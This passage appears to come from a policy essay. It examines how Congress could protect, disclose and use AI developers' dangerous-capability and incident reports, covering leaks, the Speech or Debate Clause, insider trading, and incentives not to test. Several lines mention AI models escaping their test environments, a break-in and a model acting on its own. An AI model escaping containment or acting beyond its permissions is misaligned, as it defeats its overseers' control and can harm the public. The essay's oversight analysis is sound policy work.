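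The kind of information members are tempted to reveal matters as much as how often they reveal it. Snider found that most members took care to protect intelligence, but that some looked for ways to use it politically that they believed wouldn't endanger national security. In 1987 CIA analysts repeatedly briefed a small group of members who wanted sanctions on the Japanese company Toshiba for illegally selling submarine technology to the Soviet Union. The most damaging information about the company soon appeared in the press.

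An AI developer could expect similar treatment. A member who wanted stricter regulation might reveal that the company had found a dangerous capability and kept quiet about it, but would gain nothing politically by publishing the prompts or a laboratory protocol. The information most likely to leak is therefore mainly what would hurt the company. A careless member could still reveal something more dangerous. After a classified briefing, one member told an analyst that the public needed to hear it. When he reminded her that it was secret, she replied, "Well, I'm declassifying it," but her staff stopped her.

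### The Speech or Debate Clause

Prosecutors could do little to a member of Congress who read a secret AI notice aloud in a hearing. The Constitution says that senators and representatives "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for "any Speech or Debate in either House". The clause prevents presidents and courts from intimidating legislators.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gravel v. United States* (1972). On the night of 29 June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska called a meeting of his public buildings subcommittee. He read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a top-secret history of the Vietnam War, and placed all 47 volumes in the public record. He suggested that the war was the subcommittee's business because spending on it had left less money for buildings. The trial court declined to examine that reasoning, and the Supreme Court held that nobody could prosecute Gravel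 for the meeting or question him about it.

The Court extended the same protection to Gravel's aide for work that would have been protected if Gravel had done it himself. But it did not protect Gravel's reported arrangement with a private publisher, which it considered unconnected to the legislative process. So a member who read an AI notice into the record would be safe from prosecution, but the Speech or Debate Clause would not protect a member who gave the notice to a reporter.

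Even where the courts cannot punish a member for a disclosure, the member's chamber can censure them, remove them from committees or expel them by a two-thirds vote. The ethics committees of both chambers can investigate leaks of intelligence. House members must swear not to disclose classified information without authorisation, but senators take no such oath, according to the Congressional Research Service.

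The clause also gives members some leverage over officials who keep too much secret. In late 2014 Senator Mark Udall, who had just lost his seat, refused to rule out reading the Senate Intelligence Committee's study of CIA interrogation into the record if the White House kept delaying its release. The committee published the study's summary that December.

The two intelligence committees have a more orderly procedure. House Rule X and Senate Resolution 400 allow them to vote to disclose classified information in the public interest. If the president objects, the full chamber may decide. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 to release a Republican memo criticising FBI surveillance. A similar procedure for AI notices would give members a lawful alternative to leaking, though a majority could use it to publish only what suited its side.

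### Dangerous but not classified

Many of Congress's secrecy rules apply only to classified information, and a company's test results are not classified just because they are dangerous. Under the current executive order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, commissioned it or controls it. If a developer discovers on its own computers how a model could help make a nerve agent, that information belongs to the company.

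Nuclear weapons are different because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts all data about their design, whoever produced it, until the government decides otherwise. In 1979 the government used the act to obtain a temporary ban on a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, although the author said he had relied on public sources. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. The act might also cover a company's test results if a model produced nuclear weapon designs, but it would not cover results about biological weapons or hacking.

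The government could still classify its own work on a model. If the NSA tested one and added intelligence about foreign hackers, its report could be secret even though the company's version was not. The president has wide authority over classification, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2017), the Supreme Court has never directly settled how far Congress may restrict that authority.

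Disclosing a classified document is not always a crime. Attorney General John Ashcroft told Congress in 2002 that no comprehensive statute criminalised all such disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Not All Leaks of Classified Information Violate the Law*. Separate laws cover specific kinds of secrets, such as defence information and the identities of covert agents.

If Congress were notified through an unclassified summary, members could discuss it with staff who have no clearance and with outside scientists, which Senator Rockefeller could not do when he was briefed on NSA surveillance. But the House oath would not cover the summary. The House security manual applies to information classified under executive orders or the Atomic Energy Act, and under the manual, labels such as "For Official Use Only" fall short of classification.

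Congress should not extend the nuclear approach to AI by making all data on dangerous capabilities secret from the moment of discovery, because developers and independent researchers would then need permission to warn one another about a new jailbreak or to publish a way of blocking it. A narrower rule for the weapons details in a notice would protect the most hazardous material while leaving them free to do both.

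### What the two bills protect

The version of the AI Incident Reporting Act before the U.S. House of Representatives would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to create procedures for protecting sensitive reports. It would exempt the reports from public-records laws and preserve a company's trade-secret rights. The same protections would apply if Commerce shared a report with another agency.

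These protections no longer apply once the report reaches Congress. The bill borrows its definition of "agency" from a statute that excludes Congress, and it sets no secrecy rule for the ten office-holders it names. A recipient could show an unclassified notice to a lobbyist without violating the bill. The Secretary might therefore tell the recipients as little as possible, since the bill requires only that the Secretary "inform" them.

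The FRONTIER Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, protects secrets mainly by keeping them from Congress, through the need-to-know limit on incident reports and the anonymised annual summary. It also exempts outside assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Its section on incident reports contains no such exemption, so Commerce might have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions for classified and confidential business information.

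Neither bill's exemption would justify refusing a request from a committee. The Freedom of Information Act states that it "is not authority to withhold information from Congress". The executive branch has generally read this as protecting requests by committees but not by individual members.

Congress has written a better rule for another kind of sensitive business information. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The law lets the agencies brief Congress on completed reviews, but holds members and their staff to the same limits on disclosure. Congressional committees must give assurances of confidentiality before they receive information that identifies a company's business secrets, unless the company consents to its release.

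An AI law could copy this arrangement, along with the Senate Intelligence Committee's rule that it keep a written record of what classified material it shares with other senators and who receives it. The Speech or Debate Clause would still prevent prosecution for a disclosure in a hearing, but a clear rule would give each chamber a basis for disciplining members, and a record would help it identify who had seen a leaked document.

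### Trading on a warning

Removing technical details from a notice would not prevent insider trading, because the fact that a model is dangerous may itself move share prices. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are publicly traded, and Anthropic is preparing to list its shares. A notice that Commerce might suspend a leading model could affect the developer, its investors and its chip suppliers. News of a model that finds software flaws could affect security companies with no connection to the developer.

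The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that insider trading laws apply to members of Congress and their staff. It also requires them to report most share trades above $1,000 within 45 days. A recipient of an AI notice could therefore trade on it and disclose the trade weeks after the news became public.

Enforcement is difficult. In February 2020 Senator Richard Burr, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sold shares worth between about $628,000 and $1.7 million shortly before the market fell because of covid-19. He said he had relied on public news reports, and both the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without bringing charges. In a similar case, the Speech or Debate Clause might also keep prosecutors from using evidence of what a member had learned in a committee briefing.

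Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer another way to profit. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* describes allegations that Gannon Ken Van Dyke, an Army soldier, made more than $400,000 on one using classified information about the timing of the Maduro raid. People could place similar bets on when a company will release a model. The case concerns a soldier, not a legislator, but it shows that someone who owns no shares can still profit from knowing a date.

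Congress could reduce the risk by banning everyone who receives a notice, including staff and Commerce officials, from trading in affected companies or betting on related events until the information is public. Banks and law firms already keep lists of shares that employees may not trade while working on confidential deals. A list for AI notices would be short because a few companies' shares would account for most of the risk, though it should include important suppliers and investors.

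### Secrecy that hides embarrassment

Disclosing the information a company most wants to keep private may harm no one else. A developer could claim as a trade secret the number of times its models had escaped their test environments, when its concern was its reputation. The executive order on classification forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but that rule does not apply to companies' confidentiality claims.

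Legislators do not always follow the spirit of secrecy rules, and a single member can decide alone which secrets deserve protection. In 1995 Representative Robert Torricelli revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to the killings of an American innkeeper and a captured rebel had been a paid CIA informant. The agency had not properly informed the intelligence committees, and Torricelli's disclosure exposed real misconduct. The House ethics committee took no action against him because it found the chamber's secrecy rules unclear.

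Secrecy can also protect legislators. After a 1996 bombing killed 19 American airmen at the Khobar Towers complex in Saudi Arabia, the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee criticised the defense secretary for failing to respond to intelligence warnings. Snider recounts that the committee had received the same reports and done nothing with them. The committee was not responsible for security at the complex, but it could have asked the people in charge what they were doing.

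The FRONTIER Act contains a useful check on what companies redact. A developer that removes something from a published report would have to describe and justify the omission, keep the original text for five years and send Commerce an unredacted copy. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought the cuts to an outside assessor's report were too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review them. Congress has no role in that process. Letting the chair or ranking member of a responsible committee request a review would give it one, and would prevent the majority party from protecting a favoured company.

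Each secret in a notice should also have its own expiry date. Details of a software flaw could become public once most users had installed the fix, and a prompt could become public once the developer had blocked it. Weapons instructions would stay secret permanently. Commerce could disclose that a dangerous capability exists after 90 days, unless it gave the committees written reasons for waiting. At the same time, Congress could publish the dates when it received the notice and when its members first read it.

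## Whether a reporting duty makes companies test less or disclose less

A company that expects its warning to Congress to leak or turn up in a lawsuit can protect itself by not testing for dangerous capabilities. The AI Incident Reporting Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would not prevent this, because its reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows or reasonably believes, and the bill does not require developers to run any tests. For example, a developer that never checks whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen would have nothing to report about that capability.

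### How a duty could reward not knowing

Suppose a company is considering a $1 million biology trial. It thinks the trial has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous capability, and that reporting one would cost it $50 million in delays, lost customers and legal fees. The trial's expected cost is therefore $11 million ($1 million to run it plus 20% of $50 million). If the duty covers only dangers the company knows about, skipping the trial costs nothing. Raising the fine for late reports does not help, because a company that never knew about a danger cannot report it late.

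Real companies have other reasons to test. A developer that unknowingly releases a dangerous model may face lawsuits and a scandal. Customers also pay for some dangerous capabilities. Security teams, for example, want models that find software flaws, so developers will measure that skill whatever the law requires. No comparable market exists for help with nerve agents, so a company would be most tempted to cut its tests of whether a model can help someone make weapons.

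A company can also run a test and still avoid a clear conclusion. It can use few participants and weak prompts, or describe a worrying score as inconclusive. It can have its lawyers commission the test, so that attorney-client privilege covers discussion of what the result means. The company could not hide the score this way, because privilege protects conversations with lawyers and not the underlying facts. But the lawyers can delay any written conclusion that the model is dangerous.

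American courts treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but generally only if someone thinks a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company with a new, untested model could deny having thought that a dangerous capability was highly probable. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only what its risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by doing it badly or not at all.

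### Why companies might disclose more

Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report. The most forthcoming ones often suffer for it. Anthropic's report of its model's visa applications spurred the White House task force's first "action", according to Gold. Anthropic and OpenAI also received federal subpoenas and long lists of questions from House members over other incidents they had announced themselves. A competitor that never searched its own records would have avoided this scrutiny.

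A reporting duty on every developer would reduce that penalty, because a company's report would single it out less if its competitors had to report too. Keeping quiet would also carry a legal risk.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement also prompted other developers to look for similar incidents, and that they quickly found some that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. A duty to report known incidents would have made no difference until someone searched the records. A general duty therefore removes much of the penalty for telling the government about a danger but little of the penalty for looking for one.

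Frank reporting also carries legal risk. Hoefer notes that a frank report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use against the company. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. This gives companies more reason to be careful about what they write. The temporary limits on regulatory liability that Emergent described would not bind private plaintiffs or the states.

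### Evidence from other industries

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power, healthcare and cybersecurity. They found that a single system rarely helps people learn from failures while also holding them responsible, because the threat of fines discourages frank reports. They did not calculate whether reporting was worth its cost.

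Aviation has separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reports. Airlines must report certain accidents and collisions to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also voluntarily report mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA does not regulate airlines, and it removes identifying details from the reports, which the FAA generally cannot use to punish anyone. According to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations reported within ten days, but crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders get no protection. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

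Rail regulators copied this system, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the programme was ineffective. Legal protection was evidently not enough to make companies take part.

In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. This somewhat supports restricting how courts can use AI reports, though the survey measured intentions and its respondents were individuals, not companies.

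The best evidence for a compulsory system comes from data breaches. Kesari (2023) found that when states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general, consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies took more care. Victims make these complaints, so a company cannot lower the number by keeping quiet. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and Kesari found that companies there used the exemption to avoid reporting thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

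When federal rules left it unclear which defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some gave investigators confusing answers and denied that the problems affected safety. One later recalled its cars for a problem it had said did not affect safety.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found that firms afraid of lawsuits may keep fewer records of cyber incidents to avoid creating evidence. Their lawyers sometimes told outside investigators not to write a report.

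American chemicals law is the closest match to a duty to report dangerous capabilities. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that obtains information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency. For decades the law did not generally require companies to test chemicals before selling them, and critics argued that companies therefore benefited from not knowing the risks. Companies also withheld information they had. In 1991 the agency offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files for unreported studies, and companies submitted more than 10,000 of them.

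### When there are only a few developers

NASA can keep one pilot among many thousands anonymous, but it could not do the same for one of about five leading AI developers, because a useful description of the model and how it escaped would identify the company to anyone in the industry. Wei and Heim have other reasons to doubt that the aviation model would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. They also have almost no unions, which help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. And officials who work closely with a few companies could become too sympathetic to them.

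SAFE, a reporting scheme proposed weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, has some of these problems. According to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, companies would file a confidential report within four business days, but no independent body would hold the reports and the companies would get no legal protection.

If anonymity is impossible, companies need some other reason to be candid. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, recommends pilot "safe harbor" arrangements, which would legally protect companies that report early and frankly. Starting with a pilot makes sense because *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found little work on how to support voluntary reporting.

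Kara also wants to require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. He notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, although OpenAI notified European authorities. Near misses are far more common than disasters. In a hospital study Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

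Most industries make near-miss reporting voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum prefers the same for AI. Researchers broadly agree that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss. Kara's proposals on near misses and safe harbours depend on each other, because companies that had to report without protection would have a strong reason to classify very few events as near misses.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) instead favours liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour. Congress could combine the two approaches by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act does roughly this.

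### What the AI Incident Reporting Act protects

| Use of a developer's report | Position under the bill |
|---|---|
| Evidence in a lawsuit or criminal case against the developer | Barred, along with material created only to prepare the report |
| Regulation or enforcement against the developer by any level of government | Barred |
| Federal action to prevent or reduce a danger | Allowed |
| A fine for breaking the reporting rules | Allowed |
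| A case against the developer using independently obtained evidence | Allowed |
| A case against an employee or contractor | Not clearly barred |
| A congressional hearing | Not mentioned |

The exception for preventing danger is broad. If Commerce restricted a model because of a report, the developer might call this regulation, but the department could say it was reducing a risk to public safety. The protection against lawsuits is stronger.

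Courts would have to decide what counts as independent evidence. Suppose a victim's lawyers hear about a developer's report and then demand the server logs from that week. The logs existed before the report, so a court should probably admit them, but the developer could object that nobody would have asked for them without the report. A similar argument helped Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair. Congress gave him immunity for his testimony in 1987, and an appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because that testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. North's argument rested on the constitutional right against self-incrimination, which companies do not have, so a developer's case would be weaker. The bill could settle this by stating that logs and test results remain available to courts.

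The bill also seems to protect developers who lie in their reports. It bars using a report in any criminal case against the developer, even one about false statements in the report itself. Commerce could fine the company for breaking the reporting rules, but prosecutors might be unable to show a jury the false report. Congress should add an exception for cases about false statements in a report.

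### Whether a hearing could punish the company

These restrictions would not bind Congress in practice. The bill extends them, like its secrecy rules, to agencies that receive a report but not to Congress. They cover lawsuits, prosecutions and administrative proceedings, so they would not apply to a congressional hearing. The ban on using reports to regulate a developer applies to the federal government, but it could not stop Congress from passing another law.

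A hearing could therefore hurt a company that the bill protects in other settings. A committee chair could read the report aloud and ask the chief executive why the company kept using the model. Customers might leave, and investors might sell their shares. Plaintiffs could also try to quote the executive's answers in court, because testimony is not part of the report. In Watkins v. United States (1957), the Supreme Court called investigations held only to "punish" people "indefensible", but courts rarely examine legislators' motives when a hearing has a plausible legislative purpose.

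Congress should keep these hearings, because public questioning is one of its few powers over a private developer. But it could avoid singling out the company that reported first. A committee could question all the leading developers about the same danger on the same day. It could also hold its first session in private and save public sessions for companies that reported late or misleadingly.

### Comparing the remedies

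Minimum testing requirements most directly address deliberate ignorance. Congress could require a biology trial and a set of hacking tests before a company's staff use a new model widely, and again every few months. Developers would have to report all scores, alarming or not, which would leave less room for vague wording and legal advice. In the earlier example, a fine of $2 million a day for a missing test would exceed the $11 million expected cost of testing by the sixth day. Use restrictions alone would not be enough. Even if they cut the cost of reporting from $50 million to $10 million, the trial would have an expected cost of $3 million, while skipping it would cost nothing.

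A company could run the required tests half-heartedly, so outside evaluators need to be able to repeat them and read the transcripts. The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are roughly five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. However, Wei and Heim point out that regulators sometimes avoid seeking incident reports that could make them look bad.

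In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate serious incidents. The National Transportation Safety Board already investigates aviation accidents but has no power to regulate, so companies have less to fear from cooperating. GovAI also recommends independent investigations, and wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. That would be an easy way to stop companies from protecting themselves by keeping fewer records.

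Penalties for late reports work only once a company knows about a danger, but then they matter a great deal. In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed legal safe harbours, sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors to detect it. Moran's bill would make the Secretary of Commerce consider culpability and good-faith efforts when setting a fine. The Secretary could also promise lower fines to companies that search their old records and report what they find, as the Environmental Protection Agency did in 1991.

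### Employees who go to Congress

Employees may know things that no report would include, such as that a manager cancelled a test or a lawyer softened a test's conclusion. Moran's bill does not protect employees who disclose such information. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI rules, found that whistleblower protections were common but absent from New York's RAISE Act. California's SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the state attorney general or a "federal authority", but does not specify whether Congress counts as one.

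The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to any member or committee of Congress. An AI law could give the same protection to employees who report a reasonable belief that their company is hiding a dangerous capability or has avoided testing for one. It should also cancel any contract that forbids such disclosures. In 2024, OpenAI released former employees from agreements not to criticise the company after journalists revealed that the agreements existed.

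Only a few people may know about a particular test, so a company could often guess who had disclosed it. Protection from dismissal would therefore matter more than anonymity. An employee could misread a result or reveal hazardous details, so disclosures should go first to a small staff with security clearances who serve both parties. One credible disclosure would give a committee enough information to demand test records that it might not have known existed.
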